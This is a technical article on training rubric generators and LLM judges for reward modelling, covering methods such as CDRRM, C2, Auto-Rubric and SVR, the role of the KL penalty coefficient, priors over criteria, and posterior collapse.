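CDRRM adds a diagnostic step before rubric writing. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, diagnoses each response, choosing the relevant dimensions from a list of eight that includes factual accuracy, safety and conciseness. Each finding must quote the response and point to a requirement in the prompt. The teacher then turns the two diagnoses into the shortest rubric that separates the responses, and a filter keeps the rubric only if a judge using it recovers the preference label. In one example, the prompt asked for an executive summary, and the longer response broke off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric required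 a complete answer and forbade unrequested headings.

A generator trained on 3,000 such examples raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3-8B judge from 76.4% to 85.8%, averaged over three reward-model benchmarks. The same procedure reached 79.0% when the teacher wrote the rubrics in one step, without the diagnoses. More data barely helped, with accuracy rising from 85.6% with 1,000 examples to 86.0% with 12,000. These counts slightly understate how much data the method needs, because the pairs came from a dataset that had already been filtered to remove those its own judge got wrong.

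CDRRM's generator also receives both responses, but not the label, when it writes a rubric. Its distribution over rubrics is still a prior, because it is not conditioned on the preference. But if one response contains a broken sentence, the generator can write a rule against broken sentences, so much of the judging happens while the rubric is being written. OpenRubrics gives its generator a harder task, because it must predict which criteria will matter from the prompt alone.

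### Learning from misleading rubrics

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) use the failed rubrics that filtering would discard as training data. They first tested how much rubrics affect a judge on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs plain but better responses with more polished but worse ones. A randomly chosen rubric usually made little difference. For 300 pairs, they then compared rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as good or bad. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics and 49.3% with bad ones. Some of this gap follows from the definition of a good rubric, because GPT-5's rating partly measured how well a rubric distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one.

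C2 labels its training rubrics without an outside model. For each preference pair, the base model reads the prompt and both responses and writes 16 rubrics, then judges the pair under each one. The margin is the log-probability the model assigns to the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. C2 labels a rubric helpful if its margin is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric, and misleading if its margin is negative and lower than the margin without one.

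Suppose the judge has a margin of 0.4 without a rubric, and four rubrics give margins of 1.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.9. The first is helpful and the last two are misleading. The second is neither, because it leads to the right verdict but makes the judge less confident. C2 keeps the two extremes, 1.5 and −0.9, and discards any pair that doesn't have both a helpful and a misleading rubric.

For 4,648 of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, Qwen3-8B wrote one rubric that led it to the recorded preference and another that led it to the opposite. Tulu3-8B-SFT, a weaker model, did the same for 4,903. A rubric that leads a model to the recorded preference is therefore weak evidence of why anyone preferred that response, which is also a problem for the filters in OpenRubrics and CDRRM.

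The generator trains on these contrasts with DPO, with rubrics in place of responses. C2 always makes the rubric with the highest margin the winner and the one with the lowest margin the loser. This teaches the generator to write persuasive rubrics but doesn't train it to match the posterior. DPO could reach the exact posterior if each comparison instead used two rubrics drawn from the base model, with the winner picked at random and each rubric's chance of winning proportional to the probability it assigns to the recorded preference. In the sky example, accuracy would then beat brevity 82% of the time, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) is 0.82. With a penalty weight of 1, the best generator would choose each rubric in proportion to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is Bayes' rule.

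### A judge that can refuse a rubric

C2 uses policy gradients only to train the judge. GRPO trains it to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving its verdict, with a reward for each correct answer. After training, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system judges the pair again without the rubric.

Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with a judge trained by GRPO on the same preferences without rubrics.

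| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Trained judge, rubrics from the untrained base model | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Trained judge, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |

The paper emphasises that C2 matched rubrics from a model four times larger when used with Qwen3-8B. With Tulu3, it fell 12 points short. A weak model can learn which of its own rubrics work best, but it may never write one as good as a stronger model's.

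The trained generator contributed less to the gains than the judge's ability to refuse rubrics. On three of the benchmarks, replacing the generator with the untrained base model lowered scores by 1.2 points with Tulu3 and 1.5 with Qwen3-8B, while replacing the judge with one that could not refuse rubrics lowered them by 1.8 and 2.3. Training both parts without misleading rubrics lowered scores most, by 3.6 and 2.8 points. Imitating good rubrics therefore seems to leave out something useful, although removing the misleading ones also changed the generator's training method and meant the judge was not trained to refuse them.

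Refusal helps most when many rubrics are bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, C2's accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary trained judge's fell from 73% to 52%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgement as the ordinary judge. When the ordinary judge used majority voting to match that token use, it still scored about two points lower than C2 on RewardBench.

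Comparisons can also apply to parts of a judgement. *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SyncPL, which builds a tree in which each path is a line of reasoning based on proposed criteria. Fixed rules and extra computation provide a training signal for each path, so people don't have to label the intermediate steps. In principle, this can separate useful criteria from useless ones.

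### Searching for a small set

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) train no model. Their method, also called Auto-Rubric, looks for one set of criteria to use on every prompt. It works through preference pairs in batches of ten. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain the label, and a judge checks whether they lead to the right verdict. If they don't, the model revises them, up to ten times.

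The resulting pool contains many near-duplicates. To thin it out, Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into an embedding and select a varied subset. If $E$ is a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of $n$ selected criteria, the coding rate of the set is

$$C(E) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^{\top}E\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.5.$$

The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions. With embeddings of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10. Adding a duplicate of either criterion to that unrelated pair lowers the rate to 1.07, because the formula divides by $n$. The algorithm repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

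This selection does not use the preference labels, so a misguided criterion is as likely to survive as a sound one with equally distinctive wording. Only the earlier check against a single pair can filter out misguided criteria. Selecting for variety still outperformed random selection by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench.

The search stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a final step organised under five headings. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. The fact that the coding rate levelled off is weak evidence for this, because the measure has a ceiling. For embeddings of length 1, it cannot exceed 2, and 60 completely unrelated criteria would reach 1.94, so the curve would soon flatten even if people had thousands of independent criteria.

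The criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 81.8% to 84.6%. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B with the criteria scored 80.9%, compared with 78.2% for a reward model trained from the same base model on 26 million preference pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. That exaggerates the effect of the 70 pairs, because Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively and scored 74.4% without the criteria. Another reward model in the same series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86.5%. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method for compressing preferences into written principles, averaged 84.5% on the four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B as the judge, 0.1 points below the new method. With Qwen3-32B, the new method led by 2.7 points.

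### Fitting weights to a bank of criteria

*Support Vector Rubrics* (SVR) also builds a shared bank of criteria from contrasts between responses, but uses the labels to learn how much each criterion should count. A judge compares the two responses under criterion $i$ and gives a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. A difference in whether the responses pass the criterion contributes 1 point, and the judge's view of which response is better on it contributes 0.25. The overall margin is

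$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance and $\alpha_i(x)$ its relevance to the prompt. A small network calculates the relevance from the words in the prompt, ignoring their order, and gives most criteria a relevance of exactly zero.

Suppose that, of two responses about the sky, A passes the accuracy criterion and fails the brevity criterion, and B does the reverse. The values of $z$ are 1.25 for accuracy and −1.25 for brevity. With relevances of 0.7 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and 1, the margin is 1.75 − 0.375, or about 1.4. Training minimises the average of $\log(1 + e^{-F})$, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicates together. The first part is the negative log-likelihood of a Bradley–Terry model with score difference $F$. In this example, the model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred.

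This solves the gradient problem because the judge first turns the text into numbers, and gradients then adjust only the weights and the small network. SVR is a logistic regression whose features are a judge's answers to written questions. Its name is borrowed from support vector machines, which use a different loss. SVR finds a single set of weights for each prompt and has no distribution over criteria, so it cannot represent uncertainty about which standard an annotator used. The weights also can't be negative, so a population divided between preferring long and short answers would need a separate criterion for each preference.

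After each round of fitting, the method expands the bank using pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, which is why the analogy with support vectors fits. A language model writes new responses that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that distinguish them from it. The method then removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. Training ran for three rounds on data from HelpSteer3, a human-annotated preference dataset, with GPT-OSS-120B as the language model.

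On RubricBench, a test made of pairs whose surface features often mislead judges, SVR reached 82.8% accuracy using six criteria per prompt. The same judge reached 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with rubrics people wrote for each case. SVR's 24-point improvement over self-written rubrics is much larger than any gain from the other methods here, though it comes from the learned weights as well as better criteria. SVR did worst relative to human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%, perhaps because safety questions often depend on rare details that a general bank of criteria leaves out.

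### Comparing results and costs

Published accuracies are a poor guide to which method writes the best criteria. CDRRM, C2 and Auto-Rubric all tested Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, but their baseline accuracies differed by up to 12 points.

| RM-Bench accuracy with Qwen3-8B | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDRRM, untrained judge | 74.7 | 86.1 | 11.4 |
| C2, trained judge | 80.1 | 87.8 | 7.7 |
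| Auto-Rubric, untrained judge | 86.9 | 88.3 | 1.4 |

The model and benchmark were the same, so the differences in the first column must come from how each team prompted and ran the judge. For example, CDRRM's judge template switches off Qwen3's extended reasoning. The methods' final scores are within about two points of each other, and the methods with the lowest starting scores report the largest gains. Rubrics may therefore help partly by structuring the judgement, which a model can do without a rubric when given more room to reason.

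The methods also differ in what they need.

| Method | Preference pairs | What it trains | What the criteria depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | About 36,000 | Generator and judge | Prompt |
| CDRRM | 3,000, or 6,000 with a trained judge | Generator, optionally judge | Prompt and both responses |
| C2 | 5,000 | Generator and judge | Prompt and both responses |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | Nothing | Same for all prompts |
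| SVR | About 37,000 | Selector and weights | Shared bank, selected by prompt |

Filtering takes little compute. Writing and checking one rubric for each of 36,000 pairs takes about 72,000 model calls, plus those spent on rubrics that fail. Li and colleagues' policy-gradient training makes that many calls in about 47 updates of the generator. C2 writes 80,000 rubrics for its 5,000 pairs and then has to train its judge by policy gradient. Auto-Rubric needs at most about 1,500 calls to write and check its criteria. SVR probably takes the most compute to fit. If its bank held 100 criteria and the judge applied each to every pair, one pass through the data would take about 3.7 million judgements.

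The methods that need little data often rely on a larger model. CDRRM's teacher has about 29 times as many parameters as its generator, and SVR uses a 120-billion-parameter model both to propose criteria and to judge. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot overcome the limits of a weak judge's own reasoning. C2 is the exception, and its results with Tulu3 show the drawback of having no stronger model to learn from.

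The last column of the table may matter most for training a policy. A developer can read a shared set of criteria once, correct it and apply it to any response, but such a set may miss what is unusual about a prompt. A rubric written from the prompt can be more specific and still apply equally to every response the policy produces for that prompt. CDRRM and C2 write a new rubric for each pair of responses, which suits a benchmark made of pairs. But eight responses to one prompt form 28 possible pairs, each with its own rubric, so a response could win one comparison and lose the next because the rubric changed.

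## What do the prior and the divergence penalty do?

In the exact ELBO, the KL divergence from the prior has a coefficient β of 1. Most of the variational methods described so far use a much smaller value, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.001. β controls how far a preference can move the distribution over criteria, and its effect has an exact formula.

### The optimum for any β

Let $R(z)$ be the reward for criterion $z$, and look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

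$$J(q) = \sum_z q(z)\,R(z) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The answer is the prior multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled to sum to 1:

$$q^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(z \mid x)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $R(z) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(z)}{p(z \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

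$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,q^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = q^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for sequences of actions, and DPO starts from the same result for responses.

When the reward is the log-likelihood of the preference, $e^{R(z)/\beta}$ is the likelihood raised to the power $1/\beta$. In the blue sky example, accuracy, tone and brevity have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the likelihoods of the observed choice under these criteria are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

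| β | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity | Best value of $J$ | Exact ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.296 | 0.180 | −0.566 | −0.552 |
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.234 | 0.063 | −0.446 | −0.446 |
| 0.5 | 0.830 | 0.154 | 0.016 | −0.359 | −0.497 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.175 | −0.788 |

At β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, so the optimum is the posterior. A large β keeps the distribution near the prior, and a small β moves nearly all the probability to the criterion that best explains the choice. With β = 0.1, one annotator's choice counts as much as ten identical choices by annotators who all used the same criterion.

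When β differs from 1, the optimum is not the posterior, and its probabilities don't measure the confidence that the label justifies. One label justifies 70% confidence in accuracy, not 99.8%. When β is below 1, the objective can also exceed the log marginal, which is −0.446 here, so it is not a lower bound. The distribution for β = 0.1 has a lower exact ELBO than the untrained prior, which scores −0.583.

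In Poddar and colleagues' work, a user's labels share one latent variable. Where labels don't share one, a smaller coefficient on the divergence penalty is a practical choice, and the result is better described as a search for useful criteria than as inference about the annotator's criteria.

### How much one preference can change in *EvoLM*

*EvoLM* has a good practical reason to use a small β. Because its judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, the log-likelihood of a preference can vary by at most 1 nat. Under the exact ELBO (β = 1), a preference can therefore change the odds between two rubrics by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.7. For a general β the limit is $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.001 this is $e^{1000}$, or about 10⁴³⁴, which is effectively unlimited. These limits are derived from the published equations and settings, and Li and colleagues do not report them.

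The limit of 2.7 is tight for a distribution over text. If a rubric contains one word that the base model would choose with probability 1 in 1,000, that word alone adds 6.9 nats to the divergence, nearly seven times the most a single label could offset. A generator trained on the exact bound would hardly change its wording. At β = 0.001, the penalty for the same word is only 0.0069 units of reward. Since the reward Li and colleagues use in training includes 0.7 times the margin, raising the margin by 0.01 offsets that penalty. Between two well-formed rubrics, a difference of 0.01 in margin changes the optimal odds by a factor of about 1,100, even if it comes from a quirk in how the judge reads a phrase.

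A less drastic remedy would be to leave β at 1 and multiply the scores by a constant before applying the sigmoid. With a constant of 5, the probability of a preference could range from 0.7% to 99.3%, and one label could change the odds by a factor of up to 148. The optimum would still be a posterior, but under a model in which annotators apply their criteria more decisively.

GRPO changes the strength of the penalty again, because it rescales the rewards within each group but leaves the penalty alone. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups this amounts to multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards. The rewards for the four rubrics with margins of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the effective coefficient is 0.00015. If the margins were ten times smaller, it would be 0.000015. The penalty is weakest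 on prompts where the rubrics' margins barely differ, although a Bayesian update would stay closest to the prior there.

The form of the penalty also affects the optimum. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from the samples it draws. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this estimate is unbiased but that its gradient, as GRPO computes it, is that of the divergence with its two arguments swapped, so the optimum is no longer the prior times an exponential. Suppose two rubrics have equal prior probability. The posterior gives the better one 52% if their likelihoods are 0.52 and 0.48, and 73% if they are 0.73 and 0.27. With β = 1 and large groups, GRPO would give it 85% in both cases, because only the order of the rewards matters when there are two options. Li and colleagues list the same estimator among their settings. If their code differentiates it in the usual way, setting β back to 1 would not restore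 the posterior.

Vojnovic and Yun suspected that with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's training library, the reward already largely determined the trained policy. Li and colleagues used a coefficient 40 times smaller.

### A penalty too weak to preserve the format

*EvoLM*'s ablations show one consequence. Each rubric given to the judge must be a JSON list of at least two criteria, each with a description and a positive weight, and the weights must sum to between 0.85 and 1.15. The untrained model produces a valid rubric more than 85% of the time, so a generator that stayed close to its prior would too.

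| Reward for the rubric generator | Valid rubrics at step 1,000 | Policy's average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 23% | 69.5 |
| Margin | 67% | 66.9 |
| Margin and format | 99% | 69.3 |

Li and colleagues say the decline was slower under the margin reward because well-formed rubrics tend to produce more informative score gaps. Only an explicit format reward kept nearly all the rubrics valid.

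The KL penalty did not help because it was too small. For the share of valid rubrics to fall from 85% to 23%, the divergence must be at least 0.96 nats. At β = 0.001, a divergence of 0.96 nats reduces the reward by about 0.001, so before GRPO's rescaling, one more correct verdict per 1,000 rubrics would offset it. At β = 1, the reduction would be almost as large as the difference in reward between always leading the judge to the wrong verdict and always leading it to the right one.

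Because the format reward does not depend on which response won, it acts mathematically as part of the prior. A bonus of 0.3 at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a valid rubric under the optimal policy by $e^{300}$. In effect, Li and colleagues lost the base model's mostly valid formatting by weakening the penalty, then restored it with an explicit reward. No such reward protects other properties of the base model's rubrics, such as fairness to unusual but correct answers.

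The last column is harder to explain, because the policy trained with 23% valid rubrics did as well as the one with 99%, and the one with 67% did worst. Many of the invalid rubrics may still have been readable, with weights that summed to 1.2, for example. The judge may also not have needed much from the rubric.

### The same penalty applied to responses

The KL penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model has the same form as the divergence penalty on latent criteria, but it involves no uncertainty about anyone's criteria. Gong and colleagues' method, LPC, uses both. A coefficient of 0.05 weights the penalty that ties the codes inferred from a preference to those predicted from the prompt. A separate coefficient of 0.1, the $b$ of the DPO loss, controls how far response probabilities move from the reference model. Liu and colleagues apply VRM's divergences while training the reward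 model and the policy penalty in a later stage. The two kinds of penalty are easiest to confuse in *EvoLM*, where one network writes both rubrics and responses and Li and colleagues list a single coefficient for the training.

Both penalties have a Bayesian interpretation, but only one has a natural value for β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original language model as a prior over responses and updates it on the assumption that its output is optimal. Nobody observes this optimality, but assuming it turns a reward into a likelihood. Because the scale of the reward is arbitrary, the paper can absorb β into it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) accordingly writes the updated model with β in the exponent and calls it a version of the original that accounts for the reward.

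With latent criteria, the evidence is an annotator's label, and its log-likelihood is already in nats. Rescaling the log-likelihood changes the claim about how annotators behave. At β = 0.1, the likelihoods of the two labels under the accuracy criterion would become $0.9^{10}$ and $0.1^{10}$. These sum to 0.35 instead of 1, so they can't be the probabilities of the two labels under any model.

### What each prior assumes about people

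| Prior | Used for | Assumption about criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | User vectors in VPL | Tastes vary continuously around a common centre |
| Dirichlet | Objective weights in VRM | A fixed list of objectives shares out a total weight of 1 |
| Learned network | Codes in LPC | The prompt predicts which factors matter |
| Pretrained language model | Rubrics in *EvoLM* | Criteria the model tends to write are ones people tend to use |

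The standard Gaussian is mathematically convenient, but it is a strange description of a population because it is densest at the centre even when the population consists of two opposed groups with nobody in between. This mismatch adds little to the divergence penalty. Placing the groups at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.82 nats per user, compared with 0.69 for encoding only which of two equally common groups the user belongs to, and only 2% of samples fall on the wrong side of zero. The prior's symmetry is more awkward, since it makes a vector and its negative equally probable. If opposite vectors represent opposite preferences, then under the prior people who prefer wrong answers are as common as people who prefer right ones, until the labels correct this.

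A Dirichlet prior rules that out, because its weights cannot be negative. Its parameters encode whether people usually care about one objective or balance several. With four objectives and every parameter equal to 1, one objective has more than half the weight in 50% of draws. With every parameter equal to 10, the weights mostly lie within 0.07 of 0.25. However, any two weights in a Dirichlet distribution are negatively correlated, so it cannot represent a tendency for people who care more about accuracy to also care more about honesty. It also cannot give any weight to an objective missing from the list.

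LPC's learned prior makes fewer assumptions in advance, since training fits it to the codes inferred from preferences. But the divergence then no longer pulls the codes towards a fixed target. The two networks can minimise it by matching each other on any codes, even if those codes are the same for every prompt. The prior is also the same for any two people who type the same prompt.

A language model brings the most knowledge, but it is a prior over wording as well as meaning. A longer rubric is usually less probable because each extra word multiplies its probability by a number below 1. If the model could express "be accurate" in 1,000 equally likely ways, each would get a thousandth of the total probability. The exact posterior keeps them all in proportion, but training with a tiny β pushes the generator towards whichever phrasing suits the judge best. The prior also depends on the instructions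 for writing rubrics. For example, criteria that were only short labels, such as "Flow and Coherence", made up 21.9% of Qwen3-8B's criteria before training and 0.3% after it.

Even with β = 0, the base model would influence the result, because training starts from it and policy gradients can only reinforce rubrics the generator draws. 500 updates of 512 rubrics each produce 256,000 rubrics. A kind of rubric that the base model writes once in ten million draws would probably never appear, so training could not reinforce it, however good it was.

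Shan and Shao extend the idea of a prior to constitutions, which are general principles that people write for a model to follow. They describe a system that applies the same principles to every prompt, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as having all its prior probability on a single set of principles. Under Bayes' rule, no preference could then change the criteria, even if the criteria explained it badly, so there would be nothing to infer. Such a prior makes sense when developers do not want annotators to overrule the principles.

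### When the latent vector carries no information

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the same distribution for every user, and the reward network's output does not depend on the sample from it. The divergence is then zero, and the model behaves like an ordinary reward model with some unused parts. This can be correct if users do not differ, or if their labels contain no information about how they differ. It is a failure when users have distinct criteria and the model does not capture them. VRM's objective, as published, has its maximum in this collapsed state.

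Kim and Kim's results for VPL, Poddar and colleagues' method, do not fit the usual explanation, which is that the penalty adds more to the loss than the information removes. That can happen when β is near 1. Kim and Kim trained VPL on simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and counted active units, the entries of the latent vector whose mean varies noticeably between users.

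| β | Active units, 3B model | Accuracy, 3B | Active units, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 62.4% | 91% | 62.7% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 62.3% | 91% | 62.5% |

Both models collapsed under the weakest penalty. At that setting, a divergence of 1,000 nats would add only 0.0003 to the loss, so the penalty cannot have caused the collapse. With four types of user, VPL had no active units at any β tested, and its accuracy of about 57% matched the ordinary reward model's.

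Kim and Kim offer two other reasons. Compressing varied, noisy text preferences into one vector is hard, so the vector carries little useful information early in training and the reward network learns not to use it. The network can also predict many preferences from the prompt and response alone. Once it stops using the vector, nothing counteracts even a tiny penalty, and they observed the encoder's means and variances drifting back to those of the prior. The network's capacity may also matter. On the simple Pets dataset, VPL scored 99.7% with the 3B model and 75.3% with the larger one.

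To fix this, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) creates an opposite of each user by reversing all of that user's labels. An extra loss trains the encoder to give the two users mean vectors that point in opposite directions and variances that are similar, which it cannot do if it ignores the labels. SPL also uses a more flexible variational distribution and lets the model adjust how strongly the user's vector affects each reward. Its units stayed active at every β tested, and its accuracy with four types of user was 61.5% to 62.5%.

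Three tests for collapse follow from this work. Counting active units shows whether the encoder's output varies. Reversing a user's labels shows whether that output depends on the user's preferences. Replacing the inferred vector with random noise from the prior, then comparing the log-probabilities of the correct labels, shows whether the reward network uses the vector. The first test is not enough by itself, as the table's middle row shows. About 90% of units were active there, yet accuracy was within 0.2 points of an ordinary reward model's 62.3% and 62.6%. The vectors varied from user to user but had almost no effect on which response scored higher.

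### When the judge ignores the rubric

A language-model judge can fail in the same way. It has the prompt and both responses, and may favour one response regardless of the rubric. If it gives response A a probability of 0.8 under every rubric, the likelihood is constant, so the posterior equals the prior at any β. A real judge's scores would still vary slightly with the rubric's wording, and a tiny β would turn those variations into strong preferences between rubrics.

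This failure is harder to notice than a collapsed vector because an ignored rubric can still be specific, sensible and different for every prompt, and can look like the reason for a verdict it did not affect.

Using a weak judge makes it less likely that the rubrics will be ignored. A stronger judge can rely more on its own assessment, much as the larger reward network on Pets relied less on the user vector. Li and colleagues chose a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and argue that it can apply concrete criteria it could not have worked out itself. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained generator and 46.0% with rubrics from the trained one, so the rubrics clearly affected its scores.

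To test directly whether a judge neglects its rubric, one can keep the responses fixed and change the rubric. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) provides a suitable protocol, although its aim is to find unreliable verdicts. Five judges compared each pair of responses under three rubrics and in both orders. Each judge returned a single letter, and the study recorded both the letter and its probability. Under all three rubrics, the judge had to choose the better or more correct response, with different degrees of strictness, so a good judge might reasonably give the same verdict under each. A test for neglect needs rubrics that should lead to different verdicts. For the sky question, one could use accuracy, brevity, a rubric written for an unrelated prompt, and no rubric at all. If the judge gave the same probabilities under the accuracy and brevity rubrics, it would not be using them.

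The mutual information between rubric and verdict summarises such a test in one number. It is the entropy of the average verdict minus the average entropy of the verdicts under each rubric, where entropy measures uncertainty in nats. For the three criteria in the sky example, it is 0.65 − 0.47, or about 0.18 nats. It is zero if the judge's verdicts don't depend on the rubric. *EvoLM*'s bounded scores limit the mutual information to 0.11 nats under its Bradley–Terry model, however strongly the judge's scores depend on the rubric.

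Small changes in a judge's verdicts should be compared with what chance would produce. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has a judge check the same outputs against different versions of a rubric and applies McNemar's test to the verdicts that change. Suppose a new version changes 30 verdicts, 22 from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. But a rubric that changed 15 verdicts each way would show no effect on this test, even if the judge had followed it closely. Running the judge twice with the same rubric shows how many verdicts change when the rubric doesn't.

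Judges can also follow a rubric only partly and otherwise score by habit. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbering of a rubric's score levels but keeps their descriptions, so the best level might become 1 instead of 5. Once the scores are converted back, a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same results, apart from variation between repeated runs. The measured shortfall was zero or greater in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the study concludes that no judge was fully immune to the renumbering. This matters for training on margins, which depend on the exact numbers the judge gives.

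The opposite failure is a score that depends on the rubric but too little on the response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a probe that predicted judges' outputs better than chance from the rubric text alone. A lenient rubric may raise every score. An equal increase in both scores of a preference pair cancels from the margin, and it also cancels when GRPO compares responses to one prompt under one rubric. Leniency does harm near the top of the scale, where a rubric that gives both responses 0.95 or more leaves a margin of at most 0.05.

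## Should the judge be trained together with the rubric generator?

A frozen judge gives the rubric generator a stable target, but the generator can then learn only criteria that this judge can already apply. Suppose annotators preferred response A about the sky because its claims about violet light are correct, but the judge lacks the knowledge of optics to check them. A rubric about accuracy would lead the judge to choose A only a little more often than chance, while a rubric about detail would do so reliably, so the generator would learn to write rubrics that reward detail. Li and colleagues accept this limit and freeze a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses the same frozen judge for every method it compares.

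A trained judge could learn to check the claim about violet, but it could also learn to predict the labels without using the rubric. If the generator works from the prompt alone, its rubric contains no information about the label that the judge lacks, because the judge reads the prompt too. In principle, the most accurate judge therefore needs no rubric. Real judges have limited ability, and a rubric can help them by doing part of the reasoning in advance. But a judge rewarded for correct verdicts gets the same reward whether it followed the rubric or learned what annotators tend to like. If the judge stopped using rubrics, all the rubrics for a preference pair would earn the same reward and the generator would stop learning.

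### How Rubric-ARM alternates

Xu and colleagues train both the rubric generator and the judge in a system called Rubric-ARM, which starts from two copies of Qwen3-8B. In a supervised warm-up, one copy learns to imitate synthetic rubrics and the other learns to imitate judgements made using those rubrics. Three rounds of reinforcement learning follow, each on a separate share of the general-domain preference pairs in OpenRubrics.

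Each round trains the judge first, with the generator frozen. The generator writes one rubric per pair, which the system stores and reuses for several judge updates. For each pair the judge samples seven judgements, with the two responses in random order. A judgement earns one reward for picking the preferred response and another for following the required format, which consists of an explanation of how each criterion applies, an overall justification and a decision.

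The roles then switch. With the judge frozen, the generator writes six rubrics for each prompt. Each rubric receives a reward of 1 if the judge's most probable verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Both the judge and generator updates use GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

In this training, only the format reward explicitly ties the judge to the rubric, and it covers what the judge writes rather than how it decides. A judge could comment on every criterion and still pick the response it would have picked without the rubric.

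### How close is this to expectation-maximisation?

The February 2026 preprint presents the alternation as a generalised form of EM. The judge's update corresponds to the M-step, and the generator's update corresponds to an approximate E-step, with the generator as the variational distribution. The version Xu and colleagues published at ICML 2026 omits this interpretation from its description of the method.

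The comparison with EM is loose. An E-step would maximize the average log-likelihood of the preference minus the divergence from a prior. Rewarding correct verdicts instead trains the generator to maximize the marginal probability of the preference. In the sky example with three criteria, an exact E-step would leave some probability on tone and brevity, but the generator's objective is highest when all the probability is on accuracy. GRPO's KL penalty pulls the generator only weakly towards a reference model. Accuracy gets 0.4 more reward than tone, which equals the penalty for 400 nats of divergence at a coefficient of 0.001, before GRPO rescales the rewards.

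The judge's update also differs from EM. Rewarding the judge for correctness pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1, whereas an M-step would fit them to the share of annotators who prefer each response.

The generator is better described as a learned prior, and the generator and judge updates are both meant to raise the marginal probability of the observed preferences. If each update exactly maximized this probability over the parameters it changes, the probability would never fall. The procedure needs no posterior, so the trained generator's probabilities should not be read as beliefs about why an annotator made a choice.

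### Judge noise and differences between rubrics

Xu and colleagues justify training the judge first with an analysis of gradient noise. Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the judge picks the preferred response under rubric $z$, and let $u(z)$ be the gradient of $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$, the generator's log-probability of writing that rubric. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the generator's gradient estimate is $u(z)$ after a correct verdict and zero after a wrong one. Its variance has two parts:

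$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{gen}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(z)(1-p(z))\,\|u(z)\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big(p(z)\,u(z)\big).$$

The first part comes from judge noise, since the same rubric can lead to a correct verdict on one run and a wrong one on the next. The second comes from differences between rubrics, which push the generator in different directions and succeed at different rates. For the sky example, with one logit per criterion and the generator at its prior, the two parts are 0.11 and 0.19.

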